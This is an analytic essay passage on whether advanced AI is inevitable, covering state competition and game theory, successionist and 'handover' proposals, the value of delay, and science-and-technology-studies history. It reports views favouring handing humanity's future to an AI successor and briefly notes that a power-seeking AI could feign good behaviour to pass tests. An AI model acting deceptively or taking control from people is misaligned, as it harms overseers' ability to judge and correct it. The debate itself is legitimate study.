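The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who later took charge of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, turned that reason into a theory in 2015. He called it military–economic adaptationism, and explained it in a February 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. In his account, most groups can ignore a new technology until one group uses it to become richer or stronger. Neighbours must then copy that group or gradually lose land, trade and people to it. After enough rounds, only ways of life that can compete remain, even if hardly anyone preferred them.

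Competitive pressure can work without a war. Dafoe compares it to aircraft design, in which engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of building the plane and watching it crash. Leaders likewise imagine what a stronger neighbour might do and adopt its technology in advance.

Dafoe's favourite example is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early seventeenth century, Japan turned away from firearms and most foreign contact. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steam warships to demand trade, and promised to return with more. Within fifteen years the shogunate had fallen, and the new government set out to learn all it could about Western industry. Dafoe exaggerates when he says that the Japanese forgot how to make guns, since their gunsmiths never entirely stopped. But Japan did give up its restraint because of foreign power, not because the Japanese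 had changed their minds.

Japan's example also shows that restraint can last for more than two hundred years. Japan was an island and hard to invade, as the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out. Competition limited how long the Japanese could go their own way, but they had a long time until steamships shortened it. Japan also acted alone, with no treaty binding Britain or the United States to the same restraint, so the case provides little evidence about what happens when rivals hold back together.

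Wider evidence supports Dafoe's mechanism. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that leaders do more to speed up the adoption of new technology when competition between states is strong, because they fear attack or coercion. That explains why rivals hurry, but it doesn't show that they must all build the same kind of AI.

Many scholars in science and technology studies reject determinism because, when they study an invention closely, they find people making choices. Dafoe thinks both sides can be right at different scales. Someone watching the surface of the sea might see only wind and waves, but someone who noticed that the sea rises when the moon is overhead would also have found something real. He accepts that military competition has weakened in modern times. He also says that if humanity could coordinate globally, it could use AI only where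 it was safe, even before researchers had fully solved the problem of making AI do what people intend. His theory of technological competition therefore leads him to recommend cooperation, because rivalry takes that choice away.

### What people can still choose

Three weeks after Mechanize published its essay, Luke Drago replied with *Technocalvinism*. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI that works for individual users, so he too has a business that depends on his argument. His title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who will be saved before they are born. Drago thinks technologists who call the future predetermined are excusing themselves from responsibility for it.

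The Aztecs put wheels on toys but built no carts. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable draught animals, but wheelbarrows and handcarts need none. Greek craftsmen built a geared astronomical calculator in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex for well over a thousand years. *No True Scotland*, an essay on premodern technology, treats such cases as signs that technology can develop along more paths than people assume. They refute the idea that every invention appears soon after it becomes possible, but they are weaker evidence against Dafoe's argument, because a people can more easily do without carts when none of their neighbours have them.

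Drago's central claim is that people can change the order in which technologies arrive, and so change their effects. Researchers call this differential technological development. Dafoe's example is seat belts, which engineers could have designed before cars became common, preventing decades of deaths. Drago cites the Apollo programme, as well as solar and wind power, which governments subsidised until they could compete with coal. He also cites AI itself. OpenAI began as a non-profit to which donors promised a billion dollars, expecting no return, and Google published the design behind today's language models, though keeping it secret might have been more profitable.

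The AI example shows that choices affected the timing of the technology, but it is harder to say whether they affected the outcome. Dafoe notes that researchers had the basic method for training neural networks long before computers were cheap enough to make it useful, and that once computing is very cheap, somebody is likely to make the remaining discoveries. He also doubts that planners can often pick a better path, because they would have to see two workable routes that the market had not already chosen between and then predict where each one led. Even safety research may change less than it seems to. Dafoe suggests that without safety-minded researchers, companies might still have developed today's training methods, perhaps two years later, because they need AI that follows instructions. He still favours such research, especially on problems that companies would have no commercial reason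 to solve in time, such as AI that hides its aims.

Drago proposes AI systems that are superhuman in one narrow field, small models that people run on their own equipment, and assistants loyal to a single user. In 2025 he thought such tools had an advantage because AI agents still performed poorly when working alone. Agents have improved greatly since then, which makes this argument the weakest part of his case. He admits he cannot guarantee success.

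Drago's argument is stronger when he calls Mechanize's position unfalsifiable. If every technology that people gave up counts as not decisive, and every technology they built counts as decisive, no event could prove the theory wrong. Barnett and colleagues could answer by naming the decisive technologies in advance, but the one they name is AI, whose future is in dispute. Drago's other complaint, that people who believed in inevitability would not bother to recruit, is less convincing. The founders openly say that they want to bring the future sooner, and people who are sure a technology will arrive can still try to be the ones who build it.

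### Two rivals

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others do, shows when rivalry removes the choice to hold back. Suppose two rivals must each decide whether to race towards the most powerful AI or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 4. If both race, each gets 2, because they spend more and take more risks. A side that holds back while the other races gets 0. Whether rivalry removes the choice then depends on the payoff for racing alone.

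| A side's choice | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race, if racing alone pays 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Race, if racing alone pays 5 | 5 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that the rival restrains itself. Restraint then has an expected payoff of 4p. If racing alone pays 3, racing has an expected payoff of

3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Restraint is better when 4p > 2 + p, or p > 2/3, so each side wants to cooperate if it trusts the other enough. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

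If racing alone pays 5, racing has an expected payoff of

5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 3p

This is more than 4p for every possible value of p. Each side therefore does better by racing, whatever it expects the other to do, although both would prefer joint restraint to the race they get. This is the prisoner's dilemma. The game becomes one when the prize for racing alone reaches 4, the value of joint restraint.

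In the stag hunt, claiming that an outcome is inevitable can help bring it about. Suppose a government thinks its rival is 80% likely to hold back. Restraint is worth 3.2 to it and racing 2.8, so it holds back. If commentators then persuade it that nobody will ever stop building AI, and its estimate falls to 50%, restraint is worth 2 and racing 2.5. It races, and its rival now has good reason to race too. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that even if technology does not drive history, influential people's belief that it does has real consequences.

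In the prisoner's dilemma, the same claim changes nobody's decision, because both sides would race anyway. Governing is still useful there, because each side loses 2 when both race instead of restraining themselves, so both have a reason to want an agreement with penalties. A penalty of 2 for racing while the other restrains itself would cut the reward for doing so from 5 to 3 and turn the dilemma into a stag hunt. Repetition can have a similar effect. If each side would answer a breach by racing in every later round, restraint is worthwhile whenever a side values each round at least a third as much as the one before it. Both remedies require the rivals to detect cheating, and repetition works only if a single victory does not end the contest.

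### The United States and China

The American and Chinese governments both treat AI as a source of national power, and the Trump administration called its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". Observers cannot tell from the racing alone which game the two governments are in, because governments that distrust each other will race in either one. The answer depends on how each would act if it were confident that the other would hold back.

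That depends partly on how valuable a lead is. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that roughly matched one OpenAI had released only months before, and a lead that short has modest value. *Engines of Power*, by Jeffrey Ding and Dafoe, compares AI with electricity, a general-purpose technology whose military effects were broad but slow to arrive. If the comparison holds, winning depends more on using the technology across a whole economy than on being first, and rivals have time to respond. But if AI becomes good enough to speed up AI research, a small lead might grow until nobody could catch up. That would increase the gain from racing while others hold back, and remove the later rounds that make restraint worthwhile.

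The prize also depends on whether the winner could control the AI it had built. Suppose racing alone is worth 5 if the winner keeps control and nothing if it does not. A 40% chance of losing control then cuts the expected prize to 3. The payoff of 2 for a two-sided race is assumed to include the same risk already. Better evidence about that risk could therefore change the game, but only if both governments believed it. If one still expected a prize of 5, it would race regardless, and the other would have to race to avoid getting 0.

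Trust is easier with fewer players. Suppose all the rivals must hold back, and each is 90% likely to do so. With four rivals, each faces a chance of about 73% that the other three will hold back, barely above the two-thirds threshold. With five, the chance that the other four will hold back falls to 66%, and racing becomes the better choice. The United States and China lead the field by a wide margin, and each can make laws for its own companies, so AI development is closer to a two-player contest than the number of laboratories suggests. Training the largest models also takes specialised chips and large amounts of electricity, which inspectors could monitor more easily than a better algorithm running on ordinary hardware.

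In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But neither country had much to gain by breaking that rule, so their agreement is little evidence that they would accept limits that meant giving up an advantage.

The competition over AI probably includes both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. AI that makes factories and armies more effective while remaining under its owners' control clearly rewards whoever uses it alone, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and predictions of inevitability add little to the existing pressure. Superintelligence that its makers might fail to control looks more like the stag hunt. In that case, a government that is told its rival will never stop may start a race it would otherwise have avoided.

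## The case that an AI successor needs more governing

Some people who expected machines to succeed humanity have wanted far more control over them. Samuel Butler, among the first to describe machines in Darwin's terms, called on people to destroy them all. Later writers who made similar predictions have asked governments to forbid some research, or to delay AI until people can be more confident of getting a good successor.

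### Butler's war and Joy's relinquishment

In June 1863, Butler, a 27-year-old sheep farmer in New Zealand, published "Darwin among the Machines" as a letter to *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper. He treated machines as a kingdom of life alongside plants and animals, but developing much faster. He suggested that the pocket watch had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, much as some small modern animals have descended from larger ancestors. He argued that humans were themselves building the creature that would succeed them as ruler of the Earth.

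Butler expected the machines to look after people as people look after horses and dogs, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. He still wanted "war to the death" against them, and wrote that anyone who wished humanity well should destroy every machine. If this was impossible, he argued, that proved human servitude had already begun.

In his reply, Butler treats the inevitability claim as a cause for alarm, but he moves too quickly from dependence to servitude. Many people with diabetes depend on insulin without being ruled by it. The letter was also partly a joke. Two years later, in the same newspaper, Butler described machines as extra limbs that extend the human body, which is closer to the view of technologists who hope to merge with AI. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), he imagined a country whose people had destroyed every machine invented in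 the previous 271 years after a scholar convinced them that machines would supplant humans. It would be a mistake to read the letter as a policy proposal, but Butler turned the evolutionary story into a call for action by adding only one value, that humans should go on ruling themselves.

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, accepted much of Ray Kurzweil's and Hans Moravec's forecast about intelligent robots and concluded that people should not build them. He made this argument in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay published in *Wired* in April 2000. A conversation with Kurzweil in 1998 had persuaded him that such robots might arrive much sooner than he had thought, and he expected the computers of 2030 to be about a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He also quoted Moravec's claim that species almost never survive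 meeting a superior competitor.

Joy worried about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology together because their products, such as microbes or robots, might copy themselves and keep spreading, unlike a bomb, which explodes only once. He also thought these technologies would require knowledge more than rare materials or large factories, so a small group could do enormous damage. He proposed "relinquishment", or limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He wanted inspections that extended to private companies, and a code of conduct under which scientists and engineers would refuse to work on weapons of mass destruction.

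Kurzweil accepted relinquishment in narrow cases, such as tiny machines that can copy themselves in the wild. But he argued that giving up whole fields would deprive people of the cures those fields might produce and would drive the research underground, where nobody could watch it. His objection has more force against genetic engineering than against today's most advanced AI. Joy feared technologies that anyone with enough knowledge could develop. As long as the largest AI models need chips and electricity that inspectors can monitor, a ban on superintelligence would be easier for governments to enforce than Joy's argument implies.

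### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, the AI market researcher who interviewed Martin Rees, wants humanity to choose its successor carefully, not to prevent succession. In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium on the subject at the New York Academy of Sciences, which Sigal Samuel attended for Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said that AI should remain a tool, Faggella told him he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

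Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. He asked why people should insist on keeping the flame if AI could carry it much further. His essay "A Worthy Successor" describes this AI as so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life.

Faggella looks for two main qualities in a worthy successor. It must be conscious, because a universe of unfeeling machines would contain no experience. It must also have what he calls autopoiesis, the capacity to keep developing itself and to create new kinds of experience and value. He connects this with "potentia", a word from the philosopher Baruch Spinoza that Shapiro understands as something like the spark of life. Faggella uses it for all the powers by which living things survive and act, from photosynthesis to speech, and he wants a successor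 that will keep discovering more of them. Rees, who shares part of this hope, told Faggella that the true tragedy would be wasting the chance to seed a more diverse future, not losing the human species.

These criteria exclude a superintelligence that feels nothing and one that spends eternity on a single trivial goal. But neither criterion protects people, because a conscious and endlessly inventive AI could meet both and still let every human die. Wisdom might not protect them either. Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that even an AI that discovered objective moral truths might not keep humans safe. Anyone who wants people to survive has to make their survival a separate requirement.

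In *The International Governance of AI*, an essay for Emerj, the research firm he runs, Faggella calls for the kind of common authority that Sutton distrusts. Some of his premises resemble Sutton's. He writes that all species die out or turn into something else, and that technological development is a faster kind of evolution, which people may be able to slow but cannot stop. He wants a common authority because he expects nations to race for control of superintelligence unless something prevents them, and he thinks a war between them could kill everyone.

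Faggella's proposed world body would have two jobs, which he calls steering and transparency. To steer, it would keep a "map" of possible futures, good and bad, that national leaders and the public had agreed on. It would start from very distant goals, work back to what would be desirable in the next century or two and then in the next few decades, and base present policy on that. For transparency, it would set rules for developing AI and technologies that enhance the human brain, and look for countries that were stockpiling or recklessly developing them. Faggella expects these rules to be far more complicated than those limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. He has since interviewed policy scholars about how to build such institutions. In The Trajectory's *Dean Xue Lan*, one of them stresses that governance must develop as an adaptive network.

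A body able to detect reckless AI development anywhere in the world could probably also enforce a ban on superintelligence, so Faggella needs a reason to think that people can steer AI but never stop it. The best reason available to him is that a ban would have to hold forever, while steering has to work only until a worthy successor exists. That makes his plan easier than a permanent ban, though still very hard. He admits that united governance may be impossible without a war, and that people will probably never agree on which futures they prefer.

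### Handover

Handover would keep humans alive but let AI direct their future. Scott Alexander defended it in his 2026 essay "Against Against Handover", which describes several forms of it. Teslo thinks Alexander prefers the fifth, called "God". In this form, people build a godlike AI and satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned, meaning it has the goals people would want it to have. Instead of giving it detailed orders, Alexander suggests prompting it to arrange the world as it sees fit, so that it chooses a direction for itself and for humanity.

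This proposal is stricter about AI than it sounds, because somebody has to establish that the AI is aligned before handing anything over, and a mistake could be permanent. A government that took this condition seriously would need inspectors, access to companies' research and the power to make the companies wait.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published *AI 2040*, a long scenario of what waiting might involve. The group describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments act together to delay it until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, discussed the plan in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise his case for replacing a breakneck race with about ten years of slower, more transparent development, which would give researchers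 time to solve alignment.

The group also accepts something close to the inevitability claim. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. That belief led them to one of the most demanding proposals in AI policy, which would require the two strongest powers to restrain their own companies for a decade.

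Support for handover doesn't always lead to support for delay. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticises Alexander for opposing the idea that employees who think their AI company is reckless should resign and warn the public. Alexander wants to preserve what he calls "plan C", in which the more careful companies build dangerous AI as fast as they can, use their lead to make it safer, and release it only when less careful rivals are about to catch up. Buterin says this is in practice the same as a nationalist plan to win the race. Alexander supports a government-imposed slowdown, and could reply that plan C is a fallback in case governments fail to impose one. But a company following plan C would still be speeding up AI.

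Teslo's main objections concern consent and self-rule. She doubts that most of humanity would agree to such an arrangement, and finds it hard to see what democracy would mean afterwards. People might live in comfort, but they would no longer decide their civilisation's direction.

A worldwide referendum could in principle answer the objection about consent, but not the one about self-rule. Even a unanimous vote for handover would take the decision away from everyone born later. John Stuart Mill similarly argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that an individual's freedom does not include the freedom to sell oneself into slavery, because the sale ends the liberty that was supposed to justify it. Supporters could make handover reversible. But an AI that people can dismiss is working for them, however much they delegate to it, and that is not what Alexander's fifth version describes.

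In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define being in control as being able to set attainable goals, reliably achieve them, and change them later. A benevolent AI might give people nearly everything they wanted yet leave them without control, because they could no longer change what their society was for. Chin and colleagues include successionism among the ways humanity might give up setting its own goals.

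Jack Despain Zhou feels that something similar is already happening on a small scale. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026), Zhou describes a friend who asked Anthropic's model Claude to improve the fastest computer-assisted completion of *Pokémon Blue*, a game the friend had never tried to complete at speed. Within a few days the friend had a world record. Claude did the work, but the friend still chose the goal. After a full handover, people would no longer choose even the goals of their civilisation.

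Some people who welcome posthumans still oppose rule by machines. In 2010 the bioethicist Nicholas Agar argued against radically enhancing humans, partly because ordinary people would fall under the rule of beings they could not understand, even if those beings meant well. *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* (Hughes, 2026) accepts that danger but attributes it to machine minds rather than enhanced humans. Hughes, a transhumanist whom Agar had criticised, supports gradual, democratic enhancement of humans and wants a strict "immigration policy" for machine minds.

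Nobody knows how many people in AI favour handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community does, though this is a personal impression rather than a survey result. Williams also says the view is extremely unpopular with the public. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, rejected handover in late November 2026. Williams thinks Amodei's writing implies it anyway, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements.

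Mowshowitz dislikes handover too, but thinks its critics have no better plan for a world that contains superintelligence. Boaz Barak of OpenAI wants people to stay in charge by using trustworthy AI to monitor the rest. Mowshowitz notes that even this would require a cap on the speed of AI progress, which Barak does not know how to set or enforce. Not building superintelligence is the only option Mowshowitz considers no worse than handover. Anyone who rejects handover therefore still needs governments to cap the speed of AI progress or forbid superintelligence, and both are difficult.

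Some AI developers may want governments to step in. In comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, Teslo says some people in San Francisco would like an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop by themselves. Despite feeling this way, they do not think governing AI would be pointless.

### The Idle Argument

Ancient philosophers debated whether fate makes action pointless. The Idle Argument, which Cicero reports in *On Fate* (44 BC), concerns a sick man deciding whether to call a doctor. If he is fated to recover, he will recover whether or not he calls one, and if he is fated not to recover, calling one will not change that. One of these must be his fate, so he has no reason to call.

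The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, who believed in fate, replied to the Idle Argument in the third century BC that some events are fated only together with others. The wrestler Milo could not be fated to wrestle at Olympia whether or not he had an opponent, because nobody can wrestle alone. In the same way, a man may be fated to recover by calling a doctor. The Idle Argument fails because the fact that an outcome will happen does not imply that it would happen whatever anyone did.

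An AI company employee who says that superintelligence is coming anyway may be making this mistake. If it comes, it will be because engineers design it, investors pay for it and governments permit it. Even a perfectly reliable prediction that it will exist would include a prediction of what those people do.

But Chrysippus's reply does not refute every inevitability claim. He accepted that some things, such as Socrates's death on a certain day, will happen whatever people do. According to the argument from competition, superintelligence is one of these things, because if one company or country refuses to build it, another will. This is a claim about causes, so only evidence about companies and countries can show whether it is true.

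Even if AI is humanity's evolutionary successor, governments might still influence when it arrives and what it values, just as doctors cannot abolish death but can affect when it comes and how painful it is.

### What a delay is worth

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that AI has a 95% chance of succeeding humanity whatever governments do. If companies go ahead at full speed, the successor has a 50% chance of being acceptable. If governments delay it while researchers work on the problem, that rises to 70%. The numbers are invented, but they make the structure of the argument clear. The chance of an acceptable succession is

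0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475 without the delay

0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665 with the delay

The delay therefore adds 19 percentage points, although it does not make succession less likely. The gain would be 20 points if succession were certain and 10 if it had a 50% chance. A delay that improves the successor by a given amount therefore has the greatest benefit when succession is most certain.

Given the same numbers, someone who expects succession might put less effort into preventing it. Suppose a campaign for a permanent ban could cut the chance of succession from 95% to 90% without changing what the successor would be like.

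| Policy | Acceptable successor | Unacceptable successor | No succession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5% |
| Delay | 66.5% | 28.5% | 5% |
| Campaign for a ban | 45% | 45% | 10% |

The campaign lowers the chance of an unacceptable successor by 2.5 percentage points, and the delay lowers it by 19. Someone who thinks no machine successor could be acceptable would reject how this table divides the outcomes. But even *Why I am not a successionist* agrees that if human extinction were nearly inevitable, it would be worth trying to build a worthy successor.

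The weak point in the calculation is the rise from 50% to 70%. A delay that restrained only careful companies might let a careless one take the lead, which is the danger that Alexander's plan C is meant to avoid. Suppose a careless company's AI would have a 30% chance of being acceptable, and let r be the probability that the delay puts such a company in front. The chance that the successor is acceptable, if there is one, is then

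0.70(1 − r) + 0.30r = 0.70 − 0.40r

This is above the original 50% only if r is less than one half. On these numbers, a delay does more harm than good if it is more likely than not to hand the lead to a careless company. That is a reason for delay to cover all the leading companies and countries, as the AI Futures Project proposes.

Delay also has a downside. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to work out the most that could be lost. He imagined an advanced civilisation using the energy of the stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, to run human minds on computers. In that case, he estimated, each century of delay in settling the region would lose the potential for about 10³⁸ human lives.

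Bostrom concluded that avoiding catastrophe matters more than speed, even though this argument seems to favour speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny fraction of what is available, whereas a catastrophe that ends civilisation wastes all of it. He calculated that, for a utilitarian who wants as much well-being as possible, reducing the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

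Applying his reasoning to the invented example gives a similar result. Suppose an acceptable successor would flourish for a billion years if it started now, and that no other outcome has any value. A delay of d years is worthwhile as long as

0.665 × (1,000,000,000 − d) > 0.475 × 1,000,000,000

This holds for any delay shorter than about 286 million years. Against that, the ten years in *AI 2040* cost almost nothing.

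Many people do not think that failing to create future people is a loss, and care mainly about people who are already alive. Bostrom recognised that they have more reason to hurry, because the living could die before the benefits arrive. Suppose, to favour the case for speed, that an acceptable successor would save everyone still alive and an unacceptable one would save nobody. A delay then improves the average person's chances of being saved if fewer than two-sevenths of the people now alive die during it, the same fraction as in the cosmic calculation. About 60 million of the world's 8.3 billion people die each year, so about 7% would die during a ten-year delay, and it would take between three and four decades to reach two-sevenths. On these assumptions, even someone who cares only about people alive today should accept a ten-year delay, but not a delay of a century.

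### Who would judge the successor

All of these calculations depend on people being able to tell an acceptable successor from an unacceptable one. Critics can fairly object that nobody has explained who would decide or how they would check. Alexander's condition is that people determine "to our own satisfaction" that the AI is aligned, but "our" could mean one company's safety team, the American and Chinese governments, or more than eight billion people. Teslo doubts anyone could ever determine this. Faggella wants humanity to choose its successor well, but also says people must admit there is no universally right set of values to choose by.

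Even if everyone agreed on the standard for a successor, checking whether an AI met it would be hard. Scientists have no accepted test for whether a machine is conscious, and a machine trained on human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has any. Good behaviour is also weak evidence of good intentions. An AI seeking power would have good reason to behave well until it had that power, so a trustworthy AI and a deceptive one could pass the same tests. Because humanity could hand over the world only once, nobody could learn from an earlier failure.

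Forethought's essay lowers the standard by asking only that handover lead to a better future than human direction would, but somebody still has to judge whether the AI meets it. The essay also argues that, on many philosophical views, the objectively valuable is whatever people would want after ideal reflection. If so, a worthy successor would pursue that rather than some alien good. But people cannot look up what they would want, and if they asked the AI, they would be relying on the judgement they were trying to check.

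Supporters of delay can give a better answer by agreeing that nobody can judge yet. Kokotajlo's group wants the ten years so that researchers can learn how to check whether an AI is aligned, and Faggella's world body would keep revising its map as people learned more. Neither the group nor Faggella needs to know today what a worthy successor looks like to argue that companies should not create a successor by accident in the meantime. But this answer works only if researchers eventually succeed. If by 2040 they still could not tell a benevolent AI from one that was pretending, governments would have to risk allowing superintelligence anyway or keep extending the delay until it amounted to a refusal.

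## The case that no technology develops by itself

Sutton, Barnett and Faggella want different things from AI, but all three say governments can at most delay its development. Scholars in science and technology studies (STS) think this gets the history of technology wrong. When they study inventions that now look inevitable, they usually find several rival designs and identifiable people choosing between them. If that is also true of AI, the people making it could act differently. Whether they could all choose not to build it is a harder question, and STS scholars have studied it much less.

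### How the bicycle got its shape

In the 1870s bicycle riders sat on top of a huge front wheel, and by the end of the 1890s they rode something close to the modern machine, with two low wheels, a chain and air-filled tyres. Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The social construction of facts and artefacts*, argued that histories like this look like simple progress only because people tell them backwards from the design that won.

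The pedals of the high-wheeler, or penny-farthing, turned the front wheel directly, so each turn carried the rider forward by the wheel's circumference. A 40-inch wheel covered about 3.2 metres per turn and a 56-inch wheel about 4.5. The athletic young men who rode for sport therefore wanted bigger wheels. But a rider perched that high could fly over the handlebars after hitting a stone, and women and older men saw mainly a dangerous machine. Women also had to cope with long skirts and public disapproval. Some manufacturers built higher wheels for the sportsmen. Others lowered the front wheel or moved the saddle back, and Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879 used a chain to drive the rear wheel. The Bicyclette failed commercially, although it now looks like the ancestor of every modern bicycle.

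Pinch and Bijker call this "interpretative flexibility". Groups that see different problems in the same machine push its designers in different directions. They call the end of such a dispute "closure", and they found that people can reach it without solving the original problem. John Dunlop, for example, introduced his air tyre in 1888 to reduce vibration. Sporting cyclists on high wheels had no trouble with vibration, many engineers expected the tyre to slip on mud, and passers-by laughed at it. Then riders with air tyres began winning races so easily that organisers gave high-wheelers a head start, and the sportsmen adopted the tyre for its speed. Advertisers tried to reach closure by simply claiming that a problem was solved. In the 1987 version of their study, reprinted in Johnson's anthology *Technology and Society*, Pinch and Bijker quote an 1880 advertisement that promised "almost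 absolute safety" on a machine that engineers knew was dangerous.

Cyclists chose to judge designs by speed, though they could have cared more about comfort or price, but physics determined which tyre was faster. A chain also lets a small wheel turn several times for each turn of the pedals, which gives a rider the speed of a high wheel without the height. Once enough people wanted to ride both fast and safely, physics allowed few good designs. If Allan Dafoe is right, competition between states may narrow the choices about AI much as racing narrowed them for cyclists.

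Luck played a larger part in the success of the plastic Bakelite. Its inventor published the process in 1909, but hardly anyone saw its promise for about ten years. In 1918 sellers dumped wartime stocks of phenol, one of its ingredients, on the market, which made Bakelite cheap enough to compete with celluloid. Pinch and Bijker leave open whether it would have become important otherwise. Another cheap plastic would probably have come along eventually, so the cheap phenol explains Bakelite's success better than it explains why the world has plastics.

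### Missiles, gyroscopes and self-fulfilling forecasts

Weapons ought to be a harder case, because rival states build them to use against each other. A book review published by the American Physical Society (1994) describes the widely accepted view that "technological imperatives" drove much of the Cold War arms race. Ballistic missiles became increasingly accurate during that period, but the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), rejected the idea that this was a natural result of technological change.

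How much accuracy a missile needs depends on its target. A nuclear warhead that misses the centre of a city by a kilometre still destroys much of the city, but a concrete missile silo can survive all but a very close hit. Analysts compared warheads' ability to destroy silos with a formula:

K = Y^(2/3) / CEP²

Y is the explosive yield, and CEP is the radius of the circle within which half the warheads would land. Halving that radius makes K four times as large, the same increase as making the bomb eight times as powerful. Planners who wanted to destroy silos therefore had a strong reason to pay for accuracy. The US Air Force wanted to be able to destroy silos early on. The US Navy first built its submarine missiles mainly to threaten cities, which required less precision.

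MacKenzie draws a comparison with airliners, which used the same kind of guidance, in which gyroscopes and accelerometers track movement without outside signals. Once these systems drifted by only about one nautical mile per hour, airlines stopped paying for more accuracy, and manufacturers competed on price and reliability instead. Accuracy in airliners levelled off, while it kept improving where customers still wanted more.

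This is good evidence that technology doesn't develop by itself, but weaker evidence against the argument from competition. MacKenzie shows that strategy set the direction of the technology, but the strategy was partly a response to a rival. American planners wanted to hit silos partly because the Soviet Union had built them.

MacKenzie also studied forecasts that come true because people believe them. The laser gyroscope, which detects rotation with beams of light instead of a spinning wheel, took over aircraft navigation in the 1980s. According to *Machines and Us*, Christianity Today's review of his later book *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie attributes this largely to a self-fulfilling prophecy, not to any built-in superiority. If aircraft makers expect lasers to win, they stop investing in mechanical gyroscopes, which then fall behind.

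Computer chips are the best-known example of the same process. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he revised the period to two years. From the 1990s the industry published roadmaps so that each supplier knew what the next generation of chips would need and when. A lens maker could then invest in better lenses, confident that other companies would have the matching parts ready.

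But a shared expectation can't make a design work. Around 2000, Intel expected its processors to reach 10 gigahertz within about a decade, but the chips got too hot and speeds stalled at around 4 gigahertz. AI companies order chips and electricity years ahead because they expect larger models to be more capable. That expectation leads them to fund larger models, but it doesn't make the models more capable. Larger models have become much more capable, so the forecast describes a real pattern as well as a plan. A government could change the plan by limiting what companies spend or build, which could slow the trend without disproving the science behind it.

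### The tomato harvester and technological drift

The political theorist Langdon Winner cared more about how a design affects people after it is adopted than about how it wins out over others. His essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980) describes a tomato harvester that University of California researchers began developing in the late 1940s. The machine cut the whole plant and shook off the fruit, so breeders produced firmer, less tasty tomatoes that could withstand it. It cost more than $50,000, which only large farms could afford. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, even as production rose. Winner cited an estimate that 32,000 jobs had been lost by the late 1970s.

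Winner did not think anyone had plotted this. Researchers, machine makers and large growers each followed their own incentives, and the results kept favouring the same people. Government choices mattered too. A public university did the research, and in 1964 Congress let expire a programme that had brought Mexican labourers to American farms. Within about five years, machines picked nearly all of California's canning tomatoes. Lawyers for farm workers sued the university for spending public money in ways that helped a few large businesses, and eventually lost.

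A different machine or a different labour policy could have spread the gains more widely. It is less clear that California could have done without the harvester altogether. Growers warned that without cheap labour the crop would move to Mexico. If it had, the workers might have lost their jobs anyway.

Winner's essay is better known for the story that the New York planner Robert Moses built low bridges over a parkway to keep Black New Yorkers away from a beach. Neff (2025), in *Can Democracy Survive AI?*, notes that historians largely discount this account of his motives. The harvester is the better example because it doesn't depend on anyone having a hidden motive.

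In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), Winner had explained how societies can lose control of technology without any machine having a will of its own. People adopt a device because it is useful, then rearrange work, homes and laws around it until living without it becomes very hard. For example, a family buys a car for convenience, and thirty years later the nearest shop is ten kilometres away. Winner called this drift. He also described "reverse adaptation", in which people change their goals to suit the means they have, as when a school starts teaching whatever a standardised test can measure.

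He thought some technologies leave less room for choice than the harvester did. A country that keeps nuclear weapons needs a strict chain of command to control them, however democratic it is otherwise. People who dislike that arrangement cannot remove it through redesign, so their only option is to give up the weapons.

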